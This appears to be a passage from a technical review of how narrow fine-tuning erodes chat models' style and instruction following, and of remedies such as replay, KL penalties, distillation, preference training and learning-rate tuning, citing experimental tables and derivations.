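Training on facts may shorten the letters a model writes because nothing in the loss keeps them as they were. If so, adding a term that does should prevent the damage. Shi and colleagues tested this by applying the same kind of term to different texts in turn. Other groups varied who wrote the training answers, how many weights could change, and the learning rate. Some of the results seem to conflict. General data protected the model in some experiments but not in others, and a model's own samples preserved instruction following in one setup and damaged it in another.

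### Holding old answers in place

Shi and colleagues' method, InstructReplay, is a form of replay, which means mixing general requests and their answers into the new training. It has four steps:

1. Before training, the initial model answers 9,600 general instructions once, in its usual chat template and in at most 512 tokens each. The instructions cover instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation in equal parts.
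2. Each training step combines 32 of the new factual questions with 32 of the saved general answers.
3. The factual answers get the ordinary SFT loss. At every token of the saved answers, the method compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the initial model, and penalises the KL divergence between them.
4. The total loss is the factual loss plus 0.25 times the penalty. The frozen copy plays no part once training ends.

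SmolLM3's letter about voting, which ordinary SFT had reduced to eight words, came to 195 words with InstructReplay and stayed in lowercase.

To find out which part of the recipe was responsible, Shi and colleagues varied what the model rehearsed. The table shows averages over the same six combinations of model and dataset as before. "New facts" is the rise in the share of 512 test questions the model answered correctly. "Average loss" is the mean fall over the five general benchmarks, counting any improvement as zero.

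| Text rehearsed | Trained to match | IFEval change, points | IFEval length kept | Average loss, points | New facts, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | – | −44.9 | 11% | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new factual answers | probabilities | −43.3 | 19% | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Unprompted text | probabilities | −14.2 | 62% | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions, dataset's answers | tokens | −7.4 | 74% | 7.5 | 15.7 |
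| General instructions, model's own answers | tokens | −4.0 | 82% | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General instructions, model's own answers (InstructReplay) | probabilities | −2.6 | 85% | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The drop in IFEval score depended heavily on which text the penalty was applied to. The score fell by 43 points when the penalty was applied to the new factual answers, by 14 when it was applied to unprompted text, which a model writes when it receives only a start marker and no chat template, and by about 3 when it was applied to the model's own answers to general instructions. Every variant learned about the same number of facts, so protecting the old behaviour had almost no effect on learning.

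The first comparison is partly unfair because the factual answers are short, so the penalty applied to only about a tenth as many tokens. But the unprompted text had exactly as many tokens as the general answers, so the gap between 14 and 3 points comes from the kind of text. This gap supports the idea that a chat model's style is tied to its chat template, and that rehearsal works best on text in that template.

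The result may slightly overstate InstructReplay's benefit, because its instructions, like the benchmarks, include mathematics, code and explicit formatting rules. Shi and colleagues note that they did not test abilities missing from the replay data, such as safety behaviour and work with long documents.

Two of the variants differ mainly in the source of the rehearsed answers. Both train on the exact tokens, as in SFT, but the average loss was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's. Some of that gap comes from SmolLM3, whose MMLU score fell by 18.2 points in one run and 12.3 in the other when it trained on the dataset's answers. Averaged over six runs and five benchmarks, those two drops add only about one point, so most of the gap remains without them.

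Matching tokens worked nearly as well as matching probabilities, and the mathematics explains why. With $q$ for the current model's probabilities and $q_0$ for the initial model's, the SFT gradient at a saved token $Z$ is again $q-e_Z$. Since the initial model sampled $Z$ from $q_0$, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim q_0}[\,q-e_Z\,]=q-q_0,$$

which is exactly the gradient of the KL penalty. Training on the model's own samples therefore pulls it back towards its old behaviour on average, with some added noise.

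### Answers written by another model

The dataset's answers may have done more damage because they were worse, or because another author wrote them. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, separated these explanations by keeping the content of the training answers roughly fixed and varying which model worded them. They had GPT-4.1 write answers showing a chosen trait, such as concern for animal welfare. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote the answers, and the student trained on the result. They measured the damage with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

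| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA, animal-welfare training | GPQA, self-preservation training |
|---|---|---|
| The student, Qwen3.5-4B | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet-5 | 57.1% to 60.4% | 57.1% to 60.4% |

The initial model scored between 72.7% and 74.2%, so every version did some harm, but rewrites by models from other families did two or three times as much. Having a stronger model write them didn't reduce the harm. The ranking followed the probability the student assigned to the rewritten text, but author and probability changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters. The drawback of using the student's own rewrites is that they produced weaker traits than GPT-4.1's did.

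The same paper reports an experiment closely resembling Shi and colleagues' comparison. de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers in which Claude Opus applied a particular philosophy, and its GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. With 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to unrelated general prompts mixed into the training data, the score was 68.7% and the model kept the new behaviour. When they added those answers only after the main training, the new behaviour eroded. In a separate single run, they mixed in Sonnet's answers to the same general prompts instead. The GPQA score was 38.9%, and 52.5% of responses contained a readable final answer, compared with 99.0% with Qwen's answers.

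de la Fuente and Conmy cite an earlier argument that text from another model pushes the student into an unfamiliar way of reasoning, which it then uses badly. This fits the large number of unfinished answers. It is evidence about reasoning more than about helpful style, and on MMLU the student's and the other models' rewrites showed no clear difference.

Text from another source can be harmless if the model isn't trained to imitate it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They added general text from the training data of OLMo 3, an unrelated open model. When they trained Llama to predict this text token by token, it forgot more than it did without the added text. When they used the text only for a KL penalty that discouraged changes in Llama's predictions, forgetting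 nearly disappeared. Their three tests covered science, common sense and general knowledge, so they provide little evidence about answer length, but the contrast suggests that imitation causes the forgetting. Shi and colleagues could check this for chat behaviour by applying their KL penalty to the dataset's answers, a combination missing from their table.

### Why general data helps in some studies and not in others

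Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an attempt to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. Training Qwen3-8B on the documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43% and lowered its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 85% to 45%. With a mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat data, the scores were 36% and 79%. The company tried many other proportions, and none preserved all of the instruction following, though those with at least 30% chat data preserved most of it.

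Thede and colleagues found much less benefit from general data, which gave no consistent advantage over their legal mixture. When they trained three mid-sized models on the same amount of general data instead, with the same settings, coverage fell less and output formats were better preserved, but instruction following was slightly worse and the effect on verbosity varied.

Both groups used prompts from Tülu 3, an open collection of instructions. Thede and colleagues trained on the answers that came with it, while Thinking Machines replaced them with new ones from Qwen3-8B. Thinking Machines also found that answers from Qwen3-8B preserved chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. The two studies may disagree partly because Thinking Machines trained the model on its own answers, while Thede and colleagues used answers from a different source.

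The effect of general data probably also depends on what it has to counteract. Authorship can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset's answers cut the average loss from 28.1 points to 7.5 in Shi and colleagues' runs. Training on one-sentence facts pushes a model hard towards one format, and almost any varied set of longer answers would weaken that push. Thede and colleagues' legal data was already varied and their learning rate was low, so general answers by other authors had less damage to prevent and could do about as much harm as good.

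### How a model's own samples can do harm

Thinking Machines found that even training a model on its own answers can lower its performance. The company sampled answers to Tülu 3 prompts from Qwen3-32B, then trained the same model on them with no new material. Every practical learning rate lowered the model's IFEval score.

The gradient derived above shows how this can happen. At the start of training $q=q_0$, so the average gradient is zero. But each batch contains particular tokens, and the gradient from a single sampled token has an expected squared length of

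$$1-\sum_v q_0(v)^2.$$

This value is zero only where the model is certain of the next token, and 0.5 where two tokens are equally likely. Every batch therefore moves the weights a little in a random direction. The average gradient then pulls the model back, but only at the half-finished answers in the saved data. Thinking Machines' explanation is that the changed model starts to write half-finished answers that the data doesn't cover, and errors build up over long responses.

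This is consistent with the success of replay, because replay is judged against fine-tuning without it, while self-training is judged against leaving the model alone. Thinking Machines' main experiment includes both comparisons. With the model's own chat answers in the mixture, its IFEval score was 34 points higher than after training on documents alone, but still 6 points below where it started. Shi and colleagues' models likewise lost 4.0 points on IFEval when they rehearsed their own tokens. Matching full probabilities, which removes the sampling noise, reduced the loss to 2.6 points.

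In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result when they sampled answers to a single target task from the initial model and trained on only the correct ones. The models still forgot a good deal on other tasks. Unlike replay, this method discards wrong answers, which changes the distribution, so the average gradient no longer points back to the initial model. The samples also covered only the new task, so the models did not rehearse their answers to other requests.

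### LoRA and model merging

LoRA limits every kind of change, including the change a developer wants, whereas replay protects chosen behaviours and leaves the model free to change elsewhere. In Shi and colleagues' runs, LoRA cut the average loss from 28.1 points to 13.7, but the models gained only 5.1 points on the new facts instead of 15.2. Thinking Machines found the same pattern with company documents, where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and still eroded instruction following.

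Thede and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA correction, which sets its size. Higher ranks improved legal performance but increased forgetting. The researchers also tried model merging, which combines the weights of the fine-tuned and initial models after training. Giving the fine-tuned weights more influence had the same two effects, so neither method improved legal performance without increasing forgetting.

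LoRA can learn less than full fine-tuning while also forgetting more. Marek and colleagues found this when they pretrained a small model on general web text and fine-tuned it on mathematics at a low learning rate. A developer who uses LoRA to save memory therefore can't rely on it to preserve the model's style.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Reinforcement learning often teaches a task with much less forgetting than SFT. Chen and colleagues compared the two on four Llama and Qwen chat models, with instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles as the target tasks. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own correct answers. Reinforcement learning improved the target task with no noticeable loss on other tasks. With SFT, the more a model improved on the target task, the more it lost on others.

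Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning changed forgetting little, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Fresh samples mattered more. In SFT, drawing new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, while drawing them only once from the initial model wasn't enough.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. SFT has to put probability on the given answers wherever they lie, and in the simulation it took some of that probability from the old-knowledge curve. By the time SFT had closed most of the distance to the new task, it had lost 12 points of overlap with the old knowledge. Reinforcement learning shifted the new-task curve and left the old-knowledge curve largely intact. This result depends on the model starting with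 two curves. When it started with only one, SFT lost 64 points of overlap and reinforcement learning lost 70.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a measurable version of this idea. They write $\pi_0$ for the initial model and $\pi$ for the trained one, and average the divergence between them over prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

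The larger this number, the more the model forgets on other tasks. A quadratic function of this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment and 71% with language models. Reinforcement learning keeps this number small because it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces.

The toy experiment also shows that SFT can do as well as reinforcement learning. A small network was trained to take an image of a handwritten digit and output any digit of the same parity, so 8 was a correct answer for an image of a 4. Training on most sets of correct labels changed the network a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted and used those for SFT. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm.

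A chat model that usually writes 340 tokens gives very low probability to a 30-token reply, so learning to write one moves it far from its starting point. This helps explain the damage from training on short factual answers. In one of Shi and colleagues' comparisons, the initial model first rewrote the factual answers in its own words. The average loss fell to 11.5 points, and the models still gained 12.7 points on the new facts.

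InstructReplay, however, is an exception. It trains on the same short factual answers as ordinary SFT and learns them equally well, so its divergence on the new task is presumably about as large. Yet it loses only 2.4 points. Divergence on the new task may predict forgetting well only when nothing in the training preserves how the model answers other requests.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026), a small study of a 0.6-billion-parameter pretrained model, provides a second exception. Two fine-tuned versions drifted almost equally far from the original, but one kept 83% of the original's scores on two general benchmarks and the other kept 95%. The version that kept 95% was trained on text that continued its own half-finished answers. Nie measured drift by comparing words in the outputs, which is cruder than KL divergence, so the result is weak evidence against Shenfeld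 and colleagues' rule.

On-policy training also has limited use for teaching facts. Reinforcement learning can't reward a correct answer that the model never produces, and a model that hasn't been trained on a company's documents will rarely produce the facts in them. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) avoids this problem by having the model write its own answer and learn from the next-token probabilities of a copy that has also been given the correct answer. In Shi and colleagues' runs, models trained with SDFT still lost 14.2 points on average and gained only 8.5 on the facts. If the correct answer is one sentence long, the copy may also favor short answers.

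### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the gap between SFT and on-policy training comes from poorly chosen settings. They repeated several published comparisons, including the one where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget the most. There, with a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gain on the new skill by about 1 point but also reduced its loss on general benchmarks by 9 points.

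People usually choose the training settings that score highest on the new task. Joshi and colleagues show that this can sacrifice much more general ability for a small extra gain on the task. On chemistry questions, SFT with balanced settings gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on general abilities. The settings with the best chemistry score gained another 2.2 points and lost another 7.1. Most of the loss was on tasks where the model writes an answer, including IFEval, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, as in Shi and colleagues' runs.

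Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that it reduced forgetting but never reached the same target performance, even with more training. But they compared two rates a factor of ten apart and trained on the model's own filtered answers, so they could easily have missed a better setting. *RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss because Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with varied settings, on the same chemistry questions among others, and SFT still did worse than RL. Their model had 3 billion parameters and Joshi and colleagues' had 7 billion or more, but it is unclear whether size explains the different results.

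On-policy training kept an advantage on bar-exam questions in Joshi and colleagues' own results. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT could gain at most 7.3 points and SDFT 18.5. Good settings therefore remove most of the difference on some tasks but much less on others.

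A lower learning rate preserves more of a model's general ability, even when the model learns the new data equally well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compares models that had reached the same loss on their fine-tuning data. Those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how much a model can forget in one step. The limit is proportional to

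$$\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ is the current training loss. When the loss falls to a quarter of its initial value, the learning rate can double without raising the limit. The formula also suggests why unfamiliar answers are risky. They start with a high loss, so the same learning rate leaves room for more forgetting. A limit only says how bad a step could be, however, and the actual damage may be much smaller.

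Lower learning rates slow training: in Marek and colleagues' experiments with very small models, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss was roughly inversely proportional to the rate. Adding replay let them train at a high rate without the usual forgetting. *GeRe* (2025), another replay method, kept MMLU scores relatively stable at three times the normal learning rate with full fine-tuning and ten times with LoRA, though MMLU is a poor guide to helpful style. Replay is also limited by the model's capacity. A model with 6 million parameters that Marek and colleagues had pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had no spare capacity, and could learn more Spanish only by losing English. Models of 3 or 4 billion parameters evidently had room for 9,600 facts, since they learned that many through InstructReplay with little loss.

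Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor several measures of how far the weights had moved distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones, so developers can't rely on these metrics to detect harm. Testing a few of the model's old abilities worked much better. Using only three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, they chose the same settings as they did with all nine. A developer worried about terse answers could sensibly also compare the median answer length on a sample of ordinary requests before and after fine-tuning.

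None of the learning-rate studies measured answer length, and Shi and colleagues used a single rate, 0.00001, for all their full fine-tuning. It is therefore unknown how much of the drop from 190 words to 20 would remain at a lower rate. An experiment could test this by training models on the same 9,600 facts at several rates and comparing those that had learned the same number of facts. Lower rates might not prevent the drop, because models pick up an answer format sooner than new facts.

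## Whether the earlier style is erased or suppressed

SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter before fine-tuning and eight words after it. Fine-tuning may have erased the earlier style, meaning the model would have to learn it again from scratch, or only suppressed it, meaning the model still has most of what it needs to write that way.

Intact weights don't settle the matter. LoRA leaves every original weight in place, yet Shi and colleagues' LoRA models still gave much shorter answers. What matters is whether the fine-tuned model, with all its changes active, can still use what its earlier training produced. Researchers have three ways to find out:

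- Cheap recovery: train the model briefly and see whether the old behaviour returns faster than a model without that history would learn it.
- Prompting: leave the weights alone and try to bring the behaviour back with instructions or examples.
- Traces: look for the old behaviour's machinery in the weights or internal states.

The recovery test is harder to interpret for style because, as LIMA and URIAL showed, a pretrained model can pick up a style from relatively few examples. If a terse model starts writing full answers again after a little training, it may have relearned the style rather than recovered it. Facts are easier to test because a model can't work out one person's birthday from another's.

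### Facts that only seemed lost

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, relied on this property of facts. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them and trained it to answer questions about the same people. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

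To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues trained each checkpoint for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the checkpoint from the end of training recovered to 96%. The retraining data didn't contain the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. It had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, an ability they call task alignment.

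They saw a messier version of this when they trained a real chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on eight tasks in turn. It scored 71% on finance questions right after finance training and 0% three tasks later, after training on science questions. Training on arithmetic then brought the finance score back to 62%, with no finance questions in between. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model was answering in a form the scoring didn't accept, and that the arithmetic data happened to correct this. The science score fell from 59% to 25% after the same arithmetic training and ended at 24%. Some retraining might have raised it, so the low final score doesn't prove erasure.

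*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a similar case, in which models seemed to have lost mathematical ability but regained it after training on format alone. As in the finance example, this training did not reteach the skill.

In Zheng and colleagues' work, the recovery that needed the least training involved refusals. A Llama 2 chat model had stopped refusing harmful requests after a small fine-tune, and training it for ten passes on ten refusals written by the earlier model raised its safety score from 0% to about 99%. But a test made up only of harmful requests can't show whether the model regained its judgement or learned to refuse everything. Tests of style have the same weakness, because a model could learn to write at length about anything without relearning when length is useful.

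### Recovery by distillation

Thinking Machines tried to restore instruction following in its company assistant, the Qwen3-8B model trained on 70% company documents and 30% chat data. It used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the answers and a teacher model grades every token. Here the student was the fine-tuned assistant and the teacher was the initial Qwen3-8B. Each training step had four parts:

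1. The student wrote four answers to each of 64 general requests, which had nothing to do with the company's documents.
2. The teacher computed the probability it would have given to each token, with the student's own text up to that point as context.
3. Each token $y_t$ received the reward
$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$
4. A reinforcement-learning update made tokens with high rewards more likely, and the updated student wrote the next batch.

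On average, the reward is the negative KL divergence from student to teacher, so it is highest when the two models agree. Suppose the student ends an answer after one sentence, where it gives the stop token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%. The reward for stopping is $\ln(0.01/0.5)$, or about −3.9, which strongly discourages stopping there. The method corrects the student exactly where it now goes wrong, which SFT on saved answers can't do.

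| | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After the 70% document mixture | 36% | 79% |
| After distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points on IFEval. This doesn't prove that the behaviour had survived in the student, because the teacher still had all of it and could have taught it from scratch. In another experiment, the company trained a pretrained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a copy of the pretrained model that had never had this training. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps, so a fast recovery is weak evidence that a behaviour had survived.

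The other column gives better evidence, though about a different ability. Accuracy on company questions rose by five points during a phase that used no company documents and a teacher that scored only 18% on those questions. The student can't have learned the facts from that teacher, so it probably already had them and got better at using them in answers.

The recovered model had also been only mildly damaged. The model trained on documents alone had lost far more, and restoring it would have been a much harder test. IFEval scores also don't measure whether ordinary answers returned to their earlier length.

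### Recovery by preference training

Thede and colleagues restored more without using the initial model as a teacher. After SFT on their legal mixture, the Llama models' coverage was 14.1% below its initial level. Adding DPO raised it to 4.8% above that level. Instruction following rose from 13.5% below its initial level to 1.7% below.

DPO used about 126,000 preference examples, twice as many as the SFT that did the damage. Because coverage finished above where it started, DPO must have taught the models to include more than they used to, rather than only removing an obstacle to the old behaviour. It might have taught a model with no earlier style to do the same.

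In the medical runs, Thede and colleagues applied the same preference training to the initial models and to models that had been through SFT, which makes it possible to check for lasting damage. If SFT had only suppressed the ability to advise patients, both groups should score about the same after preference training. The figures are win rates against the initial model on patients' questions.

| | SFT | SFT, then DPO | DPO alone |
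|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.2% | 81.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.1% | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.7% | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 13.7% | 71.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.4% | 59.2% | 78.2% |

SFT left no lasting disadvantage in five of the seven models. The most striking case was Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 91% of comparisons after SFT but ended within two points of the model that had skipped it. The two Gemma models did not fully catch up, and the smaller one finished 19 points behind. They might have caught up with more preference training, so the loss may not be permanent. The preference data resembled the test questions, so the test is a poor guide to whether the style would return on unrelated requests.

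### Recovery by prompting

A prompt can't change the weights, so a behaviour that returns with the right prompt was still available to the model. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers restored some lost abilities this way. Thede and colleagues note that models whose default style had changed a lot often still performed well on tests of ability when prompted appropriately. This fits the stable MMLU scores in Shi and colleagues' runs, but in both cases the tests measured what the models could solve, not whether a terse model would write a full, organised answer if asked for one.

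IFEval comes closer to that, because its prompts state the required format. After fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues' models failed to follow most of those formatting instructions, so asking was usually not enough. The models' answers shrank less on BBH, where the prompts include worked solutions, than on MATH-500. This is weak evidence that examples can bring back behaviour that instructions can't.

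Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt, which draws a chat style out of pretrained models, would make a better test. If a terse chat model given the same prompt wrote answers as long and well organised as the pretrained model's, it could hardly have lost the ability to write them. If it stayed terse, fine-tuning would have changed more than its default style. Longer, well-organised answers still wouldn't show that anything learned in RLHF had survived, since pretraining alone can supply the style and the prompt might be drawing on that.

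### Fast suppression and slow erosion

Fine-tuning could suppress a model's style early on and erase it later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found this order in small models trained on an artificial language. Nested rules generate each sequence in the language, and every symbol can be expanded in several interchangeable ways. They pretrained the models on all of these expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half.

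The model soon almost stopped producing the excluded half of the expansions. But when an excluded expansion appeared in the prompt, the model's internal state was nearly the same as for a permitted equivalent, and it still predicted the next token well. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Luo and colleagues explain this by how far the weights move in $t$ steps. Steps that all point the same way move them a distance proportional to $\eta t$, while random steps partly cancel and move them a distance proportional to only $\eta\sqrt t$. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for a consistent push, which matches suppression, and to $1/\eta^2$ for random drift, which matches erosion. A learning rate ten times lower would delay suppression tenfold and erosion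 a hundredfold, leaving a much longer period in which the old behaviour is hidden but intact.

The same order appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, while its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that. When Luo and colleagues put French back into the training data, models from before the deterioration recovered it immediately and later ones relearned it much more slowly. The recovery tests on chat models lack this kind of comparison.

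Shi and colleagues trained for only 300 steps, so suppression is plausible, but a threshold from a small bilingual model is weak evidence for where erosion starts in a chat model. Luo and colleagues came closest to testing answer style when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models to prefer particular indentation and string formatting. In that experiment, the two timescales separated only in limited cases.

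Palit and colleagues offer a mechanism for the early, reversible part, again for facts. In their simplified model, the input for fact $i$ is

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. When training on new facts begins, the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact moves in nearly the same way:

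$$\dot h_a\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their internal states. Since the old facts all shift together, the differences between them remain. But the shift favours the kind of answer that the new facts have, so the model stops giving the old answers.

They tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, by editing its weights after fine-tuning. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components ordered by size,

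$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots,$$

and they subtracted only the largest, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, from each matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also weakened the new facts, as partly undoing the training would. However, once the model had learned some of them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones.

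This edit is a cleaner test than retraining because it doesn't show the model any of the old answers. If the account extends to style, a terse model should not recover by itself. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the common shift receded only when it stopped helping the model with the new facts, and answering in one sentence keeps helping as long as every training answer is one sentence long. Applying the same edit to one of Shi and colleagues' models and measuring answer length would show whether the model still has its old style.

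### Brevity written into the weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did measure answer length in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, but they first made five chat models terse by editing their weights directly, then checked whether ordinary fine-tuning made them less terse.

They first recorded the models' internal activations on prompts with and without a request for a very brief summary. The average difference gave a direction $d$ associated with brevity. They then strengthened that direction in matrices throughout the model:

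$$W'=W+a\,dd^\top W,$$

with a strength $a$ that varied by layer. Finally, they trained the edited models either with SFT on 262,144 general examples or with RLHF. The table gives the average length in tokens of answers to 300 questions.

| | Initial | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
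| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

SFT returned SOLAR to its initial length and took Qwen3 most of the way back, while the Llama models stayed terse or became terser. RLHF left all five close to their edited lengths. To see whether training had undone the edit, Glass and colleagues compared the edit $E$ with the later change $U$ from fine-tuning and calculated

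$$-\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\|E\|^2},$$

which is 1 if training exactly cancels the edit and 0 if it cancels none of it. After SFT on the brevity-edited models, the average was 0.0004, or 0.04%. A second edit, which suppressed refusals, gave a similar result, with much of the behaviour returning after SFT and almost none of the edit reversed.

Two unrelated changes to large matrices usually overlap very little, so a low figure alone is unsurprising. But SFT changed the weights along the brevity direction 1.65 times as much as along a random direction, yet barely reversed the edit. SOLAR must have returned to longer answers in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

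Every question came with an instruction to be very brief, so the table shows how long the models' answers are when asked to be short, not their default length. Glass and colleagues also didn't measure how the same SFT affects answer length in unedited models, so SOLAR's 128 tokens may reflect the style of the new data rather than a return of the old style.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about helpful style, because a compact edit produced the brevity, whereas narrow fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model in ways nobody chose. It is mainly relevant to how much the other tests can prove. The edit stayed in SOLAR's weights after it stopped having an effect, so a trace of RLHF in a terse model's weights wouldn't show that the model could still use it. Likewise, Thinking Machines' assistant may have regained its IFEval score through new changes that compensated for the damage,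 without using the original mechanism again.

### Which parts of the style probably survive

The case for suppression is strongest for length, openings and formatting. Token-by-token comparisons suggest these features depend on a small share of the tokens in an answer. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning at a low learning rate are unlikely to destroy the ability to write a greeting or a numbered list.

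It is less clear whether fine-tuning erases or suppresses instruction following. Explicit requests often failed to restore it, while distillation and DPO each restored it almost completely. Following an instruction requires a model to notice a requirement, remember it and shape the whole answer around it, so fine-tuning can damage more parts of this ability than of a preference for short answers. It is harder still to tell what happens to a model's ability to judge what a particular reader needs. Most of Thede and colleagues' models regained that ability for patients' questions, but only after extensive training on preferences of that kind.

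All of this applies to fairly short fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that with enough further training, a style that was only suppressed would erode. Researchers could repeat their comparison of relearning speeds with a chat model, fine-tuning it on short facts and saving checkpoints. They would then train each checkpoint, along with the pretrained version of the same model, on a few dozen full-length answers about cooking. If the terse checkpoints regained their old style in letters and travel advice much sooner than the pretrained model acquired it, the style had survived. The checkpoint where that advantage disappeared would show when suppression had become erasure.

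## What this shows about the fragility of alignment training

Developers use post-training to make a model helpful, to make it refuse dangerous requests and to shape the opinions it expresses. If 300 steps of training on harmless facts can reduce a letter to one sentence, the other results of post-training may be fragile too. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. RLHF gave the model its helpful style.
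2. Narrow SFT on harmless data removes that style.
3. Refusals and values come from the same kind of training.
4. Narrow SFT on harmless data therefore removes refusals and values just as easily.

The conclusion that alignment training is fragile is partly right, since fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened refusals in several models and, in one experiment, undid most of a trained change in behavior. But a loss of style doesn't reliably show what else a model has lost, because style, refusals and opinions seem to depend on different training data and don't always change together.

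Narrow SFT often removes the helpful answering style, at least from a model's default answers, though the size of the loss varies widely and further training can often restore it. The claims about where style, refusals and values come from are harder to defend.

### Few changed weights

One reason to expect RLHF's effects to be fragile is that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights alone. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. They calculated the share of weights that stayed the same,

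$$1-\frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n},$$

where $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after, $n$ is their number, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ by more than 0.00001.

| Training stage | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| PPO, a 7B Mistral model for mathematics | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
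| SFT, several models | 6% to 15% |

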